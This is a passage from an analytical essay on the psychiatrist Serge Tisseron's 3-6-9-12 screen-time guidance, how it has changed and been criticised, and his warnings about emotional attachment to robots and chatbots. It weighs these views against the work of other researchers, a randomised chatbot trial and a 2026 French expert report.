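Missonnier reports that Desmurget's 2019 book advises no screens at all before six, twice the age of Tisseron's first limit, and less than an hour a day after that. The book also calls screens a disaster. Tisseron would let a four-year-old watch a short film that a parent has agreed to. Borst and Poirel dismiss the neuroscientist who popularised the phrase "digital cretins", evidently Desmurget, as having no real standing in child psychology. This argument about his credentials is weaker than their criticism of the studies.

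In April 2025, five learned societies covering paediatrics, public health, child psychiatry, ophthalmology, and health and the environment called for no screens before age six, The Jerusalem Post reported. According to News4Health, they said the official message of "no screens before three" was clearly insufficient. They wrote that there was no longer any doubt that screens and their content, even "educational" content, do not suit a small developing brain. They cited language delays and problems with attention and memory that health workers and teachers had seen in children before primary school.

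The reports do not mention Tisseron. The societies were criticising the health authorities' message, which is also the slogan he made popular. They are more certain than the evidence allows. Teachers' classroom observations cannot separate the effects of screens from those of everything else in a child's home, and the societies themselves say that exposure is higher in disadvantaged households. The vocabulary figures for *Dora* are also hard to reconcile with the claim that no content is suitable.

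Tisseron is not known to have replied to this appeal. He had already explained why he avoids total bans, telling FRM that he didn't think one should be "so categorical" about all digital tools, even for children under three. In the opening chapter of his 2024 edition, he asks why campaigns against the dangers of screens have so little effect, and considers whether children have too much suffering to forget or too few alternatives.

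The Commission écrans had taken a middle position in 2024. It recommended no screens before three and discouraged them until six, asking that any use at that age be rare, educational and accompanied. It also proposed no phone before 11, no internet access on the phone before 13 and no social networks before 15. e-Enfance, a child-protection charity, said these proposals were in line with 3-6-9-12. The two approaches are similar, but the commission's minimum age for social networks is three years higher than the one on Tisseron's early poster.

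The government acted on the lower threshold. An order of 27 June 2025 changed the national charter for childcare, according to Caf (2025), a bulletin from a family benefits office. The charter used to describe leaving a child under three in front of a screen as "not recommended", but it now forbids exposing such a child to one. Service-Public, the government's information site, confirms that the ban took effect on 3 July. It applies to nurseries and childminders, so parents remain free to decide at home. The ban is stricter than Tisseron's advice because its wording makes no exception for a tablet used with an adult.

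### From "rule" to "3-6-9-12+"

Tisseron's early poster already had a column on what children need at each age, next to the four limits. Comparing it with the 3-6-9-12 association's later poster, *Apprivoiser les écrans et grandir*, and recent leaflet shows what he and his colleagues removed.

| | "Rule" poster | "Markers" poster | "3-6-9-12+" leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tisseron's term | Rule (*règle*) | Markers (*repères*) | Markers (*repères*) |
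| Before 3 | No TV | Play, talk, stop the TV; digital tools only with an adult | Play, talk, stop the screens; digital tools only with an adult |
| 3 to 6 | No personal console | Limit and share screens; none at meals, before sleep or to calm the child | Set a screen time; same bans |
| 6 to 9 | No internet | Create with screens; explain the internet | Create and play with screens; explain the internet |
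| 9 to 12 | No social networks | Choose with the child when to get a phone; parents decide whether the child goes online alone | Same |
| After 12 | Social networks allowed | Online alone at agreed hours; Wi-Fi off at night | Same, plus "let's not spy on them" |
| At any age | Limit, choose, talk | Adds: encourage what children create | Adds the "3 A" |

The "3 A" are alternation between activities, accompaniment, and learning self-regulation (*apprentissage de l'autorégulation*). The posters no longer give age limits for consoles and social networks, although the 2024 book still has a section on why children should wait for secondary school before joining social networks. The advice still includes prohibitions, but they now mostly concern situations, such as a television in the bedroom or a tablet at dinner. A parents' guide from UNAF (2023), the national union of family associations, still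 uses the old name, calling the advice a "rule".

The tone of the markers has softened. The poster told parents that a television left on harms a child's learning even if the child isn't watching. The leaflet says it "can harm" learning and advises parents to avoid leaving it on for long. The leaflet also often replaces "you" with "we", and tells parents that a child's retreat into screens is usually a sign of suffering. Official advice, by contrast, has become firmer. *Ecrans. Quels sont les effets avérés sur les enfants* (Gracci, 2025) reports that French child health records have told parents since January 2025 not to leave a child under three in a room with a screen on.

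Hardly any of these changes can be traced to the critics. Tisseron explained the change from "TV" to "screens" to FRM by saying that television was the main screen when he launched the petition. Self-regulation was already central to the 2013 Academy report, which also criticised studies that looked only at hours of use. The 2024 edition's short section on thinking about use rather than screen time therefore continues an argument that Tisseron had helped to make.

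The softer wording, "can harm", came after years of complaints about weak studies, and the new edition's section on informing families without making them feel guilty came after Martin's interview. Martin or Missonnier may have had some influence, but neither the leaflet nor the book's table of contents credits them. The 2024 commission also wanted to avoid blaming parents, but it cannot have inspired the section on families, because the book's proofs date from November 2023, two months before the commission existed.

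## The warnings about artificial empathy and attachment to machines

Tisseron's advice on screens has softened, but his warnings about machines that talk have sharpened. In 2015 he was mostly forecasting the effects of robots that hardly anyone owned. More than half of French people now use generative AI, and nearly 70% of those aged 15 to 24 use it regularly, according to an AFP report in Blick, *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* (2026). Some of his forecasts can now be compared with evidence.

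### From the cuddly toy to the machine that answers

Papadoudi-Ros (2018), in *Serge Tisseron, Le Jour où mon robot m'aimera. Vers l'empathie artificielle*, summarises the 2015 book in detail. Tisseron asks why people are so ready to believe that robots have emotions, leaving aside whether they ever really will. He answers that people attribute intentions, feelings and even thoughts to everything around them. Following the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, he traces attachment to objects from the toy that calms a small child to the possessions that support an adult's self-esteem. An object can serve as a slave, a witness to a shared past, an accomplice or a partner in emotion. A partner has to give something back, and a robot, unlike a teddy bear, can appear to do so.

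Artificial empathy strengthens the projection. Tisseron told Le Quotidien du Médecin that humanoid robots combine three things people used to keep apart: objects that owners can use as they please, images that can take the form of a dead relative, and partners that communicate by tone of voice and facial expression.

People who know a machine has no emotions may still behave as if it did. In *Le robot doit rester un outil comme un autre*, a column for the Swiss newspaper Le Temps, Tisseron (2018) credits the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum with noticing this in the 1960s. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements into questions, and some users confided in it. Tisseron calls this "cognitive dissonance", though psychologists normally use that term for the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

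Tisseron also warns that robots can give companies power over users. People tell a machine they like about their feelings, weaknesses and illnesses, and the machine passes this on to the company that built it. He calls such robots "super-servants" that are also "super-informers". The company can use this information to steer the user, and small design choices make this easier. For example, a male voice gives an impression of competence, and advice on healthy living can gradually turn into orders. Users may eventually prefer robots to people because robots are more predictable, and then expect other people to be as available and gratifying as the robot.

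ELIZA is good evidence for the first steps, since people confided in it even though it could not detect emotion. The later steps were mostly conjecture in 2015. Tisseron's column relies on the Cambridge Analytica scandal as evidence of manipulation. In that scandal, tens of millions of Americans received political advertising matched to their personalities. It showed that companies could gather intimate data on a huge scale. It did not show that the advertisements changed many votes, and it did not involve robots.

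His remedies follow from the argument:

- Robots should not look like humans, children or animals, and should have less "personality", so that people see them as tools.
- The user should always control when the robot is switched on and off.
- The law should protect privacy and personal identity, and give people a right to silence the chips in connected objects.
- Primary schools should teach children to program robots and take them apart.
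- Where a job involves a relationship, as in care or teaching, the robot should help the professional and not replace them.

The first two suit robots better than chatbots. A chatbot has no face to redesign, and its users can already close it, so an off switch does little for someone who doesn't want to turn it off. The rule about professionals is easier to apply to chatbots, because it concerns who is responsible for the patient or pupil.

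### A friendly reception

Papadoudi-Ros, an education researcher at the Université de Lorraine, raises no real objection to any of this and welcomes the book as a critical contribution. Papadoudi-Ros also cites the sociologist Jean-Jacques Simard, who suggested asking what existing school systems are likely to do with new technologies rather than what the technologies will bring us, and concludes that citizens need to take part in technical choices.

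The medical press made the book sound more frightening. A second article in Le Quotidien du Médecin calls it a "cry of alarm", but notes that Tisseron neither condemns technology as a whole, as the philosopher Jacques Ellul did, nor asks for a ban on certain robots. In his interview with the paper, Tisseron called the surgeon's robot assistant unquestionable progress. He also approved of humanoid robots that meet patients in hospital corridors and ask how they are, which is hard to reconcile with his advice against giving robots a human appearance.

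Neither *L'emprise insidieuse des machines parlantes* nor *Machines maternelles* seems to have had a comparable critical review. Proulx (2025), in *Serge Tisseron, Le jour où j'ai tué mon frère*, gives a mainly descriptive review of a different book, in which Tisseron uses AI to recreate a missing photograph of himself and his brother. An essay on Benoît Labourdette's website, *For More Interactions with Machines*, is enthusiastic about talking to machines, but it also approvingly cites Tisseron's remark that people should not be machines towards each other. It presents AI's "unconditional respect" as a benefit, while Tisseron thinks this quality will make people intolerant of one another.

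### Dumouchel and Damiano: emotion as coordination

The philosophers Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano pose a deeper challenge in *Vivre avec les robots* (2016). Its publisher and reviewers present the book as a study of social robotics, not a reply to Tisseron, so it is best read as criticism of a view he shares.

Tisseron assumes that emotions exist inside a person and that a robot merely imitates their outward signs. Dumouchel and Damiano think social robotics is moving away from this view. The summary by Open Road Media, which publishes the English edition as an e-book, describes emotions as "a continuum between two actors" who adjust their behaviour to each other in real time. Suppose a care-home robot lowers its voice for an upset resident, she calms down, and the robot responds to that. For Tisseron, the resident has a feeling and the robot fakes one. On the rival account, the emotion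 is their mutual adjustment, so it is wrong to call the robot's part in it fake.

A review of the English edition in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, also titled *Living with Robots*, finds weaknesses in Dumouchel and Damiano's case for a coordination theory of emotion. They note that people react to each other's emotions quickly and without reflection. The reviewer answers that inner emotions can also be quick and unconscious, and that much psychological research assumes they are. Dumouchel and Damiano also appeal to mirror neurons, which fire both when someone displays an emotion and when someone else watches. The reviewer objects that this description already identifies an emotion in the person being watched, separately from the observer's response. These are good objections. People also have emotions when they are alone, which a coordination theory has more difficulty explaining.

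Even if Dumouchel and Damiano are right, most of Tisseron's argument about manipulation still holds. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin in 2015 that the danger came from underestimating what the robot's programmers and maintenance services would learn about its owner, not from treating a one-sided relationship as mutual. That danger doesn't depend on what an emotion is. If anything, a robot that takes a full part in an emotional exchange would be better placed to influence its owner than one that only simulates one. Their view would weaken his claim that the slogan "Emotional robot has empathy" is a lie, since that claim depends on his view of what empathy is.

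There is also a practical disagreement about how independent robots should be. According to IxTheo's library summary, *Living with robots*, Dumouchel and Damiano think social robots need some social autonomy and must become actors able to change the rules of their dealings with humans. Paré, in *Living with Robots, Essay about Artificial Empathy*, calls their project one of "co-evolution". Tisseron wants robots to have little independence and to look like tools. His position is safer if a company controls the robot, because a robot that can change the rules of a relationship can do so in the company's favour.

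### The debate with Laurence Devillers

Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at Sorbonne Université who has worked on detecting emotions since the 2000s, challenged Tisseron in a podcast debate. April, the free-software association that transcribed it as *Le robot, mon ami ?*, dates it to July 2018, but the speakers discuss the Covid lockdown and Tisseron's new book on talking machines, so they must have recorded it in 2020.

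Tisseron described American soldiers who had become attached to their bomb-disposal robots. Some became depressed when a machine was damaged, some asked for military honours for a destroyed one, and some wanted the same machine back, with the same serial number, whatever the repair cost. Devillers objected that these were remote-controlled devices, not robots. Tisseron accepted the correction, which if anything helps his case, since the soldiers had bonded with machines simpler than robots. But it also suggests that attachment doesn't depend on a voice or artificial empathy, the features that worry him most.

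She objected mainly that frightening talk captivates people and makes them forget how little, in her view, machines can really do. She had watched many elderly and disabled people use robots and had seen little confusion between machine and human. People projected feelings onto robots knowingly, as a man might with his beloved car. She also cited a 30% error rate for systems that read emotions from faces, and asked what use they were.

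Tisseron answered that he was anticipating risks, not afraid. He distinguished two judgments people make about a thing. One is whether it has goals of its own, and people are not fooled by machines on this point. The other, quick and intuitive, is whether to let it into their circle of relationships. In a note he added to the transcript, he wrote that the risk is that we feel as much at ease with machines as with close family, and so don't look critically enough at the machines' attempts to influence us. This is a better version of his argument than his warnings about people who believe a robot loves them, because it holds even if, as Devillers observed, few people are confused.

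They agreed on much else. Devillers thought manipulation was a real problem, giving the example of someone who asks a smart speaker for a pizza and gets one from a merchant who may have paid to receive the order. Both wanted more education. Tisseron said the 3-6-9-12 markers could apply to talking machines too, and that smart speakers were unsuitable for children under three and probably for those under six. Devillers said she agreed completely.

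Tisseron and Devillers differed over who should act. Tisseron said parents should not have to wait for committees of experts before hearing about the risks. Devillers didn't want to leave everything to experts either, but she rejected the idea that education was up to parents, and pointed to a Californian law that requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines. Her objection resembles the complaint Tisseron's critics made in 2013 that he asked too much of families. But he also told her that the state should not leave robots to their manufacturers, as it had left cars to theirs for fifty years.

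Part of Devillers's reassurance is out of date. She said that the machines were not intelligent enough to fool people, and that anyone could learn to expose them by steering the conversation until they produced nonsense. That is much harder with the chatbots of 2026. Her observation that people can enjoy a machine's company without mistaking it for a person may still hold.

### What happens to people who use chatbots

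The best test so far is a randomised trial that Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published in 2025. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

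Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is what Tisseron would predict, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot for longer. No group went without a chatbot either, so the trial can't show whether having one makes people lonelier.

The trial's randomised comparisons give Tisseron less support. He argues that the voice creates the illusion of a human presence and so encourages attachment. At first, people who used a voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, although this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to produce less emotional dependence than open-ended ones, which is some evidence against the idea that confiding in a machine strengthens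 the bond. Four weeks may be too short for a lasting attachment to form, and the trial did not test whether a company could exploit such an attachment.

### From "hybrid machines" to colleagues

Tisseron has changed his position on some of this, or at least his emphasis. The leaflet by Pièces et main d'œuvre quotes his 2001 article in the journal *Médiamorphoses* on how video games teach children about the world of tomorrow. He wrote that people would have to treat computers and robots "alternately" as equivalents of human beings and as inert mechanisms, and credit them with human reasoning and even emotions while using them. He added that children might learn this faster than adults, thanks to their toys, and that it would be "catastrophic" for parents or teachers to stop them.

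The leaflet cuts the passage in several places, so some qualifications may be missing. The word "alternately" also matters, because Tisseron has feared since 2015 that people will stop switching back and treat the machine as a person all the time. Even so, he once thought it catastrophic to keep children from such machines, and later advised keeping smart speakers away from children under six. He doesn't seem to have explained the change. By 2020 he could point to machines that record what children tell them, which the toys of 2001 mostly did not.

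His support for robots in therapy is easier to reconcile with the warnings. He wrote two chapters of Dunod's *L'enfant, les robots et les écrans*, one of which calls therapy with robots a promising field of research. Other chapters describe work with autistic children and adolescents in which a therapist is present and the robot helps with the treatment, as his 2018 column recommends. A strict ban on childlike robots would cause difficulties, though, because it could rule out Nao, a small humanoid robot with a round face and laughing eyes. Le Quotidien du Médecin mentions Nao's benefits for autistic children.

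The clearest tension is between the title of that column, that the robot must remain a tool like any other, and a lecture Tisseron gave in March 2026. Fourcaud (2026), in *At Ludoviales, Serge Tisseron warns*, quotes him as saying that people must learn to treat AI "as colleagues rather than tools". His reason is sensible enough. People trust a tool to work, but AI makes mistakes, so its work needs checking, as a colleague's does. But in the same lecture he accused designers of using a "deceptive anthropomorphism" to keep people hooked, and said that many people look to AI for a kind of substitute mother. Telling people to think of AI as a colleague encourages the habit he warns against, while calling it "an unreliable tool" would have made the same point without doing so.

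The headline of his September 2026 interview with Élucid attributes to him the claim that AI is more dangerous than screens and social media. He said nearly the same in 2020, when he told Devillers that smart speakers were as dangerous for young children as screens, and more so because they collect data. He now gives a different reason, the "economy of attachment". No study has measured the harms of AI and of screens on a common scale, so the ranking is a judgment about where the technology is heading.

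The business model is also less settled than the phrase implies. If users pay a fixed subscription, long conversations cost the company money, and attachment is profitable only if it keeps users from cancelling. If the company earns money from advertising or paid recommendations, a trusting and talkative user is worth much more.

### The commission of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, after 55 hearings, a government-commissioned panel of nine experts gave President Macron a report on generative AI and people's vulnerabilities. The summary on the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's official page, *Protéger sans empêcher*, warns that excessive anthropomorphism and flattery, especially in AI companions, create a risk of emotional dependence. The psychiatrist Raphaël Gaillard, one of three co-chairs, told AFP that such a system is always available and that its only intention is to keep the user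 online.

Tisseron was not on the panel, so this is meaningful support from other specialists. But it is not wholly independent, because he had sat on the Conseil national du numérique, the predecessor of the council that set up the panel.

In a heading of the full report, which the Élysée has published, the panel describes emotional attachment to AI as "a one-sided projection". This matches Tisseron's view rather than Dumouchel and Damiano's. The panel also has its own version of the economy of attachment, an "economy of cognition" in which human thought becomes a source of profit. But it is more cautious than Tisseron in another heading, which describes the business models of generative AI as still taking shape. The panel's first concern also differs from his. Gaillard put the weakening of people's thinking skills ahead of attachment, because people do not acquire the skills they hand over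 to a machine.

The two differ most over remedies. The panel thinks the burden of protection should not fall on users or those around them, so most of its proposals concern companies and the state. According to Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026), the panel wants strict limits on flattery and excessive anthropomorphism from the design stage, and a risk assessment before any consumer system goes on sale. It would also give authorities and approved researchers access to data on how companies train their models and make money from them, which could help show whether an economy of attachment exists. Tisseron has asked for legal limits since 2015 and now wants AI treated as a common good, but his advice to parents and users has usually been much more detailed than the rules he proposes for companies.
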